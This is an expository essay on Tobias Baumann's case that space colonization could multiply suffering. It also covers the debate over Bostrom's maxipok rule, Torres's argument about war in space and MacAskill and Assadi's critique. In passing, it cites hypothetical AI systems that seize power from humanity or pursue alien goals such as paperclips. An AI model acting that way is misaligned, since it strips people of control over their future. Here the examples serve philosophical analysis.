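# Tobias Baumann on space colonization and suffering risks, and the case against Bostrom's maxipok rule

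## Suffering risks, existential risks and Bostrom's maxipok rule

Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Tobias Baumann, who has written a book and many essays on how to prevent them, argues that space colonization could multiply suffering by many orders of magnitude unless moral and political progress comes first. By space colonization he means settlement across a vast number of planets or galaxies, not exploration, mining or a few isolated outposts. His argument bears on maxipok, short for "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", a rule the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Altruists who follow maxipok try to make it as likely as possible that humanity avoids extinction and any comparably permanent failure. The rule doesn't rank the futures in which humanity avoids such failure, or those in which it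 doesn't. In 2018 Phil Torres used the worry about suffering in space to attack maxipok explicitly, while Baumann's own work is mostly about the suffering and what might prevent it.

Baumann founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020 with Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering and ethics. The non-profit describes its top priority as avoiding worst-case futures for all sentient beings, not only humans. Vinding left in 2026 to do independent research, as he explains in *About*. Baumann previously worked in quantitative trading at Jane Street Capital and researched cooperative artificial intelligence at University College London, according to the Center's *Team* page. He also runs a website on s-risks, with essays on their types, the conditions that make them more likely and the governance of space. He sets out his views most fully in the short book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), where he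 explains what s-risks are, asks whether altruists should focus on them, and discusses what people can do now to reduce them.

Mat Rozas, in *Review of the book* (2023), reports that Baumann counts a danger as an s-risk if the total suffering it could cause is astronomical and larger than anything before it. The total depends on both how many suffer and how badly. Rozas thinks this definition gives the wrong result in some cases. If a civilization spread through the universe and everyone in it had a wonderful life except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation, the definition would count this as a serious s-risk, given enough people. Rozas also finds the definition too narrow, since it excludes industrial animal farming, which causes a great deal of suffering but not on an astronomical scale. Some dystopias fail to qualify too, because the oppressive society is too small.

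S-risks overlap with existential risks, the older and better-known category. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called extinction in a sudden disaster a bang. The definition also covers a crunch, where humans live on but never develop beyond a limited stage, and a shriek, where they or their successors do develop but realize only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, an advanced civilization arises and then slowly loses the things we value. One of his examples of a whimper is a race to colonize space, won by whoever spends every resource on sending out more colonizing probes.

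People can survive an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), give the example of an artificial intelligence that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as we have conserved giant pandas.

Three imagined futures show how the two categories differ. In the first, an asteroid kills every intelligent being on Earth and nothing takes their place. This is an existential catastrophe, but it leaves no one to suffer on an astronomical scale. In the second, a dictatorship gains permanent control, settles the galaxy and runs its economy on immense numbers of sentient machines that live in misery. Intelligent life has survived and even prospered materially, yet most people would prefer the empty planet. In the third, civilization flourishes, and might resemble the common-sense utopia MacAskill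 and Assadi describe, with a hundred billion people at any time, wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, and minimal suffering among animals and artificial minds.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor describe a mixed case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). A future already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. They count the event as an s-risk, since 10²⁵ beings is an astronomical number, but not as an existential risk, since the civilization has lost very little of its potential.

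How one classifies such a case depends on what "potential" means. If the potential worth protecting is for a future without severe suffering, then every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Max Daniel took a similar view in a talk to effective altruists, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017). He called s-risks the worst existential risks because he defined them as having the largest possible scope and severity. Baumann treats the two categories as distinct but acknowledges that they overlap. The classification matters because maxipok is a rule about existential risks, and it counts any outcome outside that category as okay.

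People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about what to work on, largely because they weigh suffering against happiness differently. Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some adherents hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, while others only give suffering more weight. Althaus and Gloor express the difference as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness it takes, on a person's values, to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Someone who expects the future to hold a hundred units of happiness for each unit of suffering, and whose exchange rate is ten to one, should be glad of anything that makes that future more likely. If their exchange rate is a thousand to one, they should not, unless they can also improve what the future contains. Baumann does not rest his whole case on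 suffering-focused ethics. According to Rozas, he argues that any plausible moral view must include a concern for reducing suffering, so a total utilitarian (who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being) also has reason to worry about s-risks.

Baumann and Bostrom also both use expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of something a million times worse than a given harm is a thousand times worse than the certainty of that harm. Rozas reports that one in a thousand is the lowest probability Baumann is willing to give to s-risks. Even at that probability, the possible suffering is so large that preventing the worst outcomes is, by this measure, among the most important things anyone can do. Rozas objects that Baumann overlooks a known problem with such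 reasoning, which philosophers call fanaticism, where a vanishingly small probability can override everything else if the stakes are high enough.

### The reasoning behind maxipok

In 2002 Bostrom stated the maxipok rule, which is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, where an okay outcome is any that avoids existential disaster. He argued that the combined probability of the existential risks is very substantial (he thought it misguided to put it below 25%) and that an existential disaster would be enormously bad. Reducing those risks should therefore be a dominant concern for anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole. He set out the arithmetic more fully a year later.

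In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many fewer lives there would be if space colonization were delayed. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10¹³. He estimates that the resources around one star could power a computer running 10⁴² operations per second, using designs that engineers have at least outlined. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or some 10²⁹ for every second.

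Bostrom also gives a smaller figure for readers who doubt that a simulated person is possible. He supposes that each star could support 10¹⁰ biological humans, which makes 10²³ across the supercluster and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives per second of delay. He says the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge.

Bostrom counts lost lives as lost value by assuming that they would have been worth living. He considers this assumption modest because people commonly suppose that most human lives today are worthwhile, and a civilization able to colonize a supercluster could probably secure at least the minimal conditions for a good life. He made a related assumption in 2002, noting that extinction is a disaster only if being alive is no worse than not existing.

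Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up colonization, even if colonizing one second sooner is worth 10²⁹ lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. Such a delay would lose a small fraction of the period in which people could live among the stars, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the usable period is a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years.

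For a total utilitarian, even a slight effect on whether colonization ever happens outweighs any effect on when it happens. Bostrom therefore calls reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" and says that the instruction to maximize expected aggregate utility can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

A line of algebra shows what the simplification involves. Let *p* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *V* the average value of the futures that avoid it, and *W* the average value of those that do not. The expected value of the future is then

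*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*.

If *V* is enormous, *W* is close to zero, and nothing we do now changes either of them much, the only quantity left to work on is *p*. This reduces a problem about the whole range of possible futures to a problem about one probability. The simplification depends on how the likely futures are distributed. In a remark that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom acknowledged that thinking in terms of existential risk works best when they divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less well when many plausible futures lie at every point in between.

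Bostrom thinks a similar conclusion follows for non-utilitarians whose idea of the good includes, say, friendship, noble character or beauty, so long as they do not value one person's welfare less because many others are also happy, and do not discount future welfare. The case is different for someone who thinks our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would be bad because it would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. Bostrom considers this a terrible loss, but in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else. He adds that if there is even a 1% chance that medical advances let some people now living survive to enjoy a colonized universe, someone with this view has a large stake in colonization.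 They also have a reason to hurry, and must weigh the danger of catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first.

Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Some existential risk remains whatever we do, since a catastrophe could begin in a distant galaxy without our knowing. Every option therefore has extinction as its worst case, and maximin favors whichever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near. By that rule, Bostrom writes, we "should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok takes probability into account, so it favors actions that make catastrophe less likely even if they cannot rule it out. Bostrom calls maxipok "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning that it sets a standard for a good enough outcome and judges actions by how likely they are to meet it.

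Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, not a principle of absolute validity, since there clearly are moral objectives other than preventing a terminal global disaster. He thought it could help people set priorities, because altruists tend to drift towards projects that feel good and away from abstract dangers that are not yet hurting anyone. MacAskill and Assadi note that he later restated maxipok as a useful rule for those acting out of impersonal concern, which leaves room for duties to family or friends.

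### Earlier work on suffering and space colonization

The astronomical numbers in Bostrom's argument had worried people concerned with suffering well before Baumann's book. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he began in 2011, Brian Tomasik estimated a chance of about 70% that space colonization by humans or their successors would cause more suffering than it reduced. The estimate leaves out any happiness that colonization might bring, so it is not a judgment that colonization would be bad overall. Tomasik thought that people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue their hopes of spreading into space in exchange for stronger safeguards, rather than try to stop colonization.

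Althaus and Gloor made the connection to existential risk explicit in 2016. They warned that colonization by humans or an artificial intelligence might produce suffering in cosmically significant amounts, and they objected that Bostrom's definition groups such outcomes with extinction. They compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures, a few of them utopian and some containing suffering on an unprecedented scale. They argued that people with suffering-focused values should work to ensure that as few tickets as possible lead to such suffering. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risks", and Tomasik now advises the center that Baumann co-founded.

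## How settling space could multiply suffering

Tomasik thought that spreading into space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. Baumann makes the weaker claim that if a civilization expanded into space on a large scale, any suffering it failed to prevent would exist in far larger amounts than anything on Earth. His argument requires only that there be much more life, not that life get worse.

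### The scale of a settled galaxy

In *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected*, Baumann (2020) puts the number of planets in the Milky Way at 100 billion or more, and the number of galaxies in the hundreds of billions. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, he said that expansion throughout the universe would scale everything up by "a million or a billion". Those factors are small compared with the number of planets, since a million Earths would need only one in every 100,000 planets in the Milky Way, and a billion would need one in a hundred.

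In the same interview, he said that existing forms of suffering would amount to an s-risk if they merely continued on a larger scale. Suppose moral progress removed 99% of the suffering on a typical inhabited world, and civilization then spread to a million such worlds. The total would still be 10,000 times what it is today. If progress instead ended a harmful practice altogether, settling more worlds would not multiply it. This is why Baumann, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Importance of the Far Future* (2020), wants social and political progress on Earth to come before space settlement.

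### Whose suffering would grow

According to Rozas, Baumann calls an s-risk incidental if the suffering is a by-product of something that benefits someone else, natural if it arises without anyone intervening, and agential if somebody causes it on purpose. Animal farming today is the obvious model for the incidental kind. In *Thoughts on space colonisation* (2020), Baumann expects factory farming to grow with the human population, because more people eat more meat.

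Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, count three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every living human. They report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living. At those ratios, another billion people would mean some 16 billion more farmed animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratios to fall, since plant-based or lab-grown meat will probably become more efficient to produce than animals, but they aren't certain, because meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years.

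Wild animals could spread to other planets without any people. Baumann thinks that taking wildlife, or even nonbiological "life forms", to other planets may be much easier and cheaper than settling humans there. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book Caleb Peppiatt wrote during an internship at Baumann's center, discusses two ways wildlife might spread. Settlers could terraform a planet, giving it an Earth-like environment, or someone could seed it with life and leave that life to evolve.

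Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a range of 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders per human on Earth. Most small species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth, often painfully. Nobody knows whether insects can suffer, or how much. If they can suffer even slightly, a planet with a thriving biosphere and no people might contain more suffering than a planet covered in cities.

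Baumann's third worry is sentient digital minds. According to Rozas, Baumann thinks these could be very cheap and profitable to create, for instance because some sciences might get their most accurate results by experimenting on enormous numbers of them. Baumann expects people to struggle to empathize with such minds, as they already struggle to with many animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the future could contain many times more powerless minds, created as tools, than powerful agents.

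These cases explain why Baumann thinks colonization and human population size matter only insofar as they contribute to the technological capacity to create large amounts of suffering. A civilization could keep its people at home and use the matter and energy of other solar systems to run sentient machines. He considers this more plausible if nobody has another use for the resources. Mining, exploration and even small colonies are not s-risks.

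Earth alone could also hold a very large number of beings. Bostrom's figures imply that all the energy of one star could run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds. Earth receives roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so the same technology could run more than 10¹⁵ minds on that light, or several hundred thousand times the present human population. This is a theoretical maximum, and it assumes that simulated minds are possible, but it means that staying on Earth would not by itself rule out an s-risk.

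### Risk factors and how they combine

The amount of suffering in a large civilization also depends on how it treats its members. Baumann calls a condition a risk factor if it isn't itself an s-risk but makes one more likely or more severe, as high blood pressure does for a stroke. Advanced technology is the most basic risk factor, because without it nobody could create suffering on an astronomical scale. The danger grows if few people try to prevent s-risks, because they haven't thought about them or don't care about the victims.

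Conflict is another risk factor. Rozas reports Baumann's concern that political instability could start arms races and give malevolent people access to dangerous technology. If Torres is right to predict wars between space settlements, expansion would cause some of the conflict that Baumann fears.

The harm malevolent actors can do depends on how easily others can stop them, so Baumann sees a danger in technology that favors defenders over attackers. People usually welcome such technology because it discourages invasion, but a ruler whom no one can invade can also torture his subjects without fear of intervention. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge's mass killings ended after Vietnam invaded and drove the regime from power in 1979, which it could not have done if Cambodia had been impregnable. The distances between stars might protect a cruel regime from this kind of intervention.

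Baumann thinks the factors together may increase the danger by more than the sum of their separate effects. As an invented example, suppose present suffering totals one unit. If technology let civilization grow a thousandfold while the treatment of each individual stayed the same, suffering would rise by 999 units. If civilization stayed the same size but a collapse in moral concern made each individual's treatment ten times worse, suffering would rise by nine units. If both happened, a thousand times as many individuals would each suffer ten times as much, and suffering would rise by 9,999 units, compared with the 1,008 we would get by adding the two separate increases.

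If this is right, most of the expected suffering lies in futures where several of the factors occur together, and removing any one of them would prevent much of it. The amount of expected suffering therefore depends on how often the factors coincide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect a civilization that has avoided extinction and settled space to be well coordinated, which would make conflict less likely in the futures where technology is most powerful. But good coordination does not guarantee concern for the powerless. Modern meat production depends on close cooperation among breeders, farmers, shippers and shops, but this cooperation does not benefit the animals.

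### An expected-value example

Suppose there is a 99% chance that suffering stays at its present level of one unit and a 1% chance that expansion multiplies it a millionfold. The expected total is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.99 units.

Expansion into space, the unlikely case, accounts for 99.99% of the expected suffering. Ending all suffering in the likely case would reduce the expected total by about 0.01%, whereas halving the suffering that expansion would bring would reduce it by almost half. Baumann said in the interview that one could argue for focusing on colonization even if it is not the most likely future, because the stakes are so much higher, though he is fairly skeptical that it will happen.

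Rozas's worry about fanaticism is weak at these odds, because people routinely take a 1% risk seriously. It would be much stronger if the chance were one in a trillion.

Even if the expected total is large, we may not be able to do much about it. According to Rozas, Baumann accepts that the long-term effects of our actions are very hard to predict and that the many other people trying to shape the future could cancel out our efforts. If a project reduces the suffering from expansion by one part in a million, it prevents 0.01 units in expectation, as much as removing 1% of all suffering on Earth today. If the reduction is only one part in a trillion, it prevents a hundred-millionth of a unit, and a campaign against factory farming might well do more. Baumann replies that early efforts are likely to be unusually effective because so few people have worked on s-risks. That is a reason for some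 optimism, but it doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

Nor does the example show that expansion would be bad, because expansion multiplies happiness too. Let Earth contain *h* units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and let *k* be a person's exchange rate of happiness for suffering, in Althaus and Gloor's sense. The net value of life on Earth is then *h* − *k*, and the net value of a millionfold Earth is

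1,000,000 × (*h* − *k*).

If *h* is two, a classical utilitarian, for whom *k* is one, would count expansion as a gain of a million units, while someone for whom *k* is three would count it as a loss of a million. Multiplication makes the result larger without changing its sign, so anyone who thinks that life on Earth is good on balance has no reason yet to oppose having more of it. A case against expansion needs a further premise, such as that a settled universe would contain more suffering than happiness, or that suffering matters more, unit for unit.

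Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate the balance of happiness and suffering by extrapolating today's humans, farmed animals and wild animals into space. The expected value was positive when they weighted each being by its number of neurons, because happy humans dominated the total, but negative when they used the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominated instead. An animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a millionth as much by the first method and a thousandth as much by the second. They also had low confidence in several other assumptions that could change the sign of the result, including the future number of insects per human and the chance that humanity will eventually improve wild animals' lives.

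### Would future agents promote what we value?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the preferences of the people or machines that will control the future are a better guide. They compare those preferences with the ones we would hold after long, well-informed reflection. The two might agree, the future agents might care about things we are indifferent to, or they might value exactly what we disvalue.

Future agents could plausibly agree with us if they care about moral reflection, since they will probably be more intelligent and have more time and knowledge. If their values drift instead, or humans lose control of the future, indifference to our values is much more likely than exact opposition, because there are so many other things to care about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with the familiar thought experiment of an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It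 has no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as we have none to paperclips.

They argue that the minds that such agents create as tools might be happy or miserable, but only as a side effect of their work. An agent who cares about happiness could instead create minds designed for bliss, and a sadist could create minds designed for agony. These minds would produce far more happiness or suffering from the same resources than minds created as tools. Most people prefer others to be happy, and societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect far more resources to go into bliss than into agony, perhaps enough to outweigh the side effects.

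On this argument, space colonization could have positive expected value even if most futures aren't good. Agents in the good futures would deliberately use many resources to create value, while those in most of the bad ones would be selfish or care about something else, and few would set out to create suffering. The good futures would then contain more net value than the bad ones contain net disvalue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space colonization has negative expected value only on views that focus relatively strongly on disvalue, such as the stricter forms of suffering-focused ethics.

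The argument works best against agential s-risks. Much of what Baumann fears is incidental suffering, which requires only indifference. Hardly anyone eats meat in order to hurt animals, for example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that side effects have sometimes outweighed intended benefits, and that some of the most discussed s-risks are of this kind. They hope that even a little concern for sentient tools would prevent much of the harm, since most suffering could probably be avoided without much loss of productivity. The history of farming gives some reason for doubt. Over the past century many people came to care more about animals, but farms confined far more of them to produce cheap meat. Digital minds would be stranger to us than pigs or chickens, and might get even less of our sympathy.

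Good futures may also be harder to achieve than bad ones. Many people want a future to contain freedom, friendship, knowledge and real achievement as well as pleasure, and consider it much worse if any of these is missing. Intense pain, however, is terrible on its own. If value depends on many things going right, while a single failure is enough to produce disvalue, a civilization that is careless about both will produce more disvalue. Selection may add to the problem, because the values that spread furthest through space will tend to be those that favor spreading. Agents who hold them may want to do good and still accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for more life.

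The deepest disagreement is about whether bliss for some can make up for agony for others. In one hypothetical world, everyone flourishes and nobody suffers. A second world contains an immense population in constant torment and an even larger number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If value is happiness minus suffering, the second world is better as long as there are enough of these barely good lives. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. People who reject it because they think no number of small pleasures can outweigh torment may also reject a settled universe in which bliss is common and torment is rare, since the number of people in torment could still be astronomical. Such views also have uncomfortable implications, as the strictest of them imply that an empty universe is better than an almost perfect one.

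Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to show that even people with strongly disvalue-focused views might have something to gain from humanity's survival, because future agents could relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Using what they call wild guesses, they suppose a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings or things we would care about. In that case, altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing the disvalue they found. They also assume that future agents put 40 times as many resources into altruistic aims as into the opposite. Multiplying these figures (0.2 × 0.25 × 40) gives 2, so the agents would relieve two units of disvalue for every unit that others created on purpose.

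The result depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to one. At 20 to one, humanity would create as much disvalue as it relieved, and at ten to one it would create twice as much as it relieved. The estimate also leaves out unintended new suffering, the kind to which Baumann's argument from farming applies.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves see limits to the hope that our descendants will decline to colonize space if they find that it would do harm. The people most likely to make that choice would have good values and be well coordinated, so they would probably have colonized space fairly humanely anyway, while indifferent or malicious agents would go ahead. They give the hypothetical example of someone who is unsure whether to adopt a disvalue-focused view, on which colonization is worth −10 if good agents control it and −100 if indifferent ones do. The option not to colonize raises the −10 to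 zero, because good agents would use it, but the −100 stays the same because indifferent agents would not.

### If space is not empty

Baumann acknowledges that expansion might reduce suffering if alien civilizations exist. Settlers could help beings who are already suffering, or occupy territory that a crueler civilization would otherwise have taken. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend the second point to human extinction, after which another species might evolve on Earth and spread into space, or extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled artificial intelligence might settle the same region. Both writers think human values would probably lead to better results, by our standards, than alien ones, so people who are pessimistic about human colonization should be even more pessimistic about the alternatives.

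Suppose that if humans did not colonize a region, others would do so with probability *p*, and the result would be *x* times as bad as human colonization. Human colonization is then the lesser evil only if *px* is greater than one. If *p* is 20%, colonization by others would have to be more than five times as bad. Any species that had yet to evolve would also start millions of years later and could reach less of the universe, which would limit the harm it could do.

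Peppiatt argues that we could not rely on settlers to relieve alien suffering, because they would need to recognize it, know how to relieve it without making things worse, and care enough to pay for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention vaccinating wild animals against rabies as a case where humans have already helped other species. People do this largely to protect themselves, their pets and their livestock.

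## What the maxipok rule leaves out

Suppose a government has to choose between two policies, C and D, with these chances of leading to three possible futures:

| Policy | Extinction | Astronomical suffering | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 80% |

Someone following maxipok would choose D. If a future of astronomical suffering does not count as an existential catastrophe, the chance of an okay outcome is 90% under D and 80% under C. If it does count as one, the chance is 80% under D and 79% under C.

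Now let extinction have a value of 0, the good future +1 and astronomical suffering −10. The expected value of C is

0.79 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.69,

and the expected value of D is

0.80 × 1 + 0.10 × (−10) = −0.20.

By this measure C is much better. It would still be better if astronomical suffering were given any value below about −0.11 instead of −10, and −0.11 is only a ninth as bad as the good future is good.

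Maxipok gives the wrong answer here because it ignores differences within each of its two categories, okay outcomes and catastrophes. If we class astronomical suffering as okay, the rule treats a galaxy full of suffering as no worse than a flourishing one. If we class it as a catastrophe, the rule treats it as no worse than an empty planet, and accepts a nine-percentage-point increase in its probability for a one-point increase in the probability of the good future.

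Bostrom's case for maxipok assumed that our choices hardly affect the average value of the okay futures or of the failures, but here they do. If astronomical suffering counts as okay, choosing D lowers the average okay future from 0.86 to −0.22. If it counts as a failure, choosing D lowers the average failure from about −0.5 to −5.

### Torres and the danger of war in space

Torres criticized the rule in "Space colonization and suffering risks: Reassessing the 'maxipok rule'", a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, and summarized the argument for general readers in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018). Torres argued that people who settled different planets would diverge, partly through natural selection but mostly through the technology they used to alter their bodies and minds. They would also develop their own languages, religions and governments.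 Eventually they might be unable to understand each other's intentions, or even to tell whether the others were conscious.

Torres thinks this would lead to a security dilemma, in which a civilization that doesn't trust its neighbor builds weapons to defend itself. The neighbor can't be sure the weapons are only for defense, so it arms too, and the danger of war grows even if both sides want peace. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape this kind of trap by setting up a state powerful enough to keep order, which he called the Leviathan. But a government can't keep order if its police arrive decades late. A message to a planet 20 light-years away takes 20 years, and a ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80.

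The threat of retaliation might keep the peace instead, as it did between the United States and the Soviet Union. Torres doubts this would work among billions of civilizations, because the victim of an attack might not know who had launched it, and might be too badly damaged to strike back. A civilization with no wish for conquest could then decide to destroy its neighbor before the neighbor could destroy it.

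Some scholars think that democracies rarely fight each other, or that trade keeps countries at peace. Torres replies that nothing guarantees that space colonies would be democratic or trade. Torres concludes that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable", and proposes replacing maxipok with maximin. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, covers Torres's argument in more detail.

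Maximin is a poor replacement for maxipok. It can't distinguish C from D, because astronomical suffering is the worst case under both and maximin doesn't account for how likely it is. Maximin would favor staying on Earth only if that ruled out astronomical suffering altogether, but Earth alone could hold enough digital minds for suffering on that scale.

Part of Torres's argument is also compatible with maxipok. In Nautilus, Torres concludes that colonization could make the annihilation of the human race more likely. If so, people who follow maxipok should also want to delay colonization, since by Bostrom's own figures reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of millions of years. The prospect of war counts against maxipok only if the wars would cause suffering that the rule gives too little weight, either because the outcome still counts as okay or because it counts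 as no worse than extinction.

When Torres discussed the paper on the website LessWrong, in *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences*, one reader objected that maxipok is mostly about preventing extinction, not settling space. Torres answered that the purpose of avoiding existential catastrophe is to reach technological maturity, which would require space colonization. Bostrom's definition gives this answer some support. If humanity stayed on Earth forever, it might survive for a very long time and still lose most of its potential, so maxipok favors settling space eventually.

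### Ćirković's reply

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2019) replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression and the urge to hold territory come from natural selection, and that beings who design themselves or copy their minds onto computers would leave such drives behind. Anyone who still expects them to fight wars must therefore show what else would cause them. But the security dilemma can arise even among peaceful people who don't trust each other, so this doesn't fully answer Torres.

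His objections about distance are stronger. A fleet would need decades or centuries to reach another star, while the defenders would have all their forces nearby and could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Nobody would need to steal, because billions of other stars would be undefended. Torres also mentions weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted entirely into energy, and at least tens of millions of years.

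Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating all kinds of colonization alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and those to the nearest stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires coped with. The delays would be long enough to have the effects Torres describes only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* adds that isolation might make war less likely, because people who share no resources with neighbors 200 light-years away have little reason to care what those neighbors are doing.

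Much depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If an attacker could destroy a civilization before it could respond, fear alone might start a war. If defenders are nearly always safe, nobody has to strike first, and Torres's prediction looks much weaker. But strong defenses would also protect the cruel regimes that Baumann worries about, making a different s-risk harder to stop.

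Ćirković finds Torres's distrust of diversity repugnant. He expects technology to produce very different kinds of people on Earth too, where they could attack each other far more easily. He therefore thinks Torres's reasoning would also justify forcing people there to stay alike. The comparison isn't exact. Torres fears diversity in space partly because no government could keep order there, whereas people on Earth could still share a government.

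Torres also suggests that someone in a settled universe would run simulations containing billions of suffering minds. Ćirković calls this biased because it leaves out the good that simulations could do, which he says would make up for the suffering "even on the most suffering-averse moral theories". That last claim is mistaken, since people with the strictest suffering-focused views would still object to the simulations.

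Ćirković says he isn't defending maxipok, and he calls the choice between maxipok and maximin "something of a red herring". He thinks people can value the spread of life and reason through the universe without calculating consequences. Even if he is right about war, maxipok still gives the wrong answer in the choice between C and D, because that choice doesn't depend on how the suffering comes about.

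### Where Baumann stands

Baumann considers it highly uncertain whether space colonization would be a catastrophe by default, and says his case doesn't depend on that being true. The case requires only a realistic chance of suffering on a vast scale and some way to reduce that chance. So he could accept most of what Ćirković says about war and still want people to work on preventing s-risks.

Baumann doesn't name maxipok in his essays on space colonization, and he doesn't seem to have argued against the rule elsewhere. But the objection follows from his views, since he thinks the amount of suffering in a future matters a great deal, whether or not humanity survives. Anyone who shares his concerns should choose C.

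But Baumann has no obvious reason to prefer Torres's alternative. Someone following maximin would have no reason to care about reducing the chance of astronomical suffering from 10% to 1%, which Baumann would consider an enormous achievement.

### Futures between the best and the worthless

MacAskill and Assadi reject maxipok mainly because it neglects ways of making good futures better. In *Beyond Existential Risk* they imagine that terrorists have acquired biological weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make society more authoritarian, lowering the value of civilization by 5% at all future times. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, its expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. Following maxipok would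 still mean choosing the world government. In *Against Maxipok*, their summary for Forethought, they call this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

They think maxipok would be justified if futures were almost certain to be either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing we did could produce anything in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

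MacAskill and Assadi question the argument that civilizations past some moral threshold might all develop towards the best possible society. An immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. A more sophisticated version of the argument is that people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so those in a very rich civilization might spend most of their resources on doing good even if they only weakly wished to. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People who did want to do good could also be wrong about what is good, and fill space with temples to their god.

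Value might also have an upper limit that any reasonably happy civilization gets close to. This fits the intuition that a utopia of a hundred billion people is already about as good as a future could be. MacAskill and Assadi reply that badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit. They imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain, and suggest that a future with ten times as many such beings would plausibly be ten times as bad.

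If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, the argument no longer supports maxipok. Civilization could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a modest utopia is nearly as good as possible, while suffering gets worse with every system that contains it, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of the worst future would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi use this conclusion, which they don't endorse, to show that a limit on value is a poor defense of a rule for preventing extinction.

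The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use, so a future that missed it would be nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that even if it is true, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share in the best way. The value of the future could then be anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much of space those groups controlled. If there were very many independent groups, their successes and failures might average out, but the average would still depend on the values that were common when settlement began, so our actions could still change it.

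Maxipok might also be a good guide if only existential catastrophes had lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi think some values, institutions or distributions of power are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. For example, advanced artificial intelligence might enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. They also agree with Ćirković that star systems would probably be easy to defend, and infer that whoever settled a system first might keep it forever.

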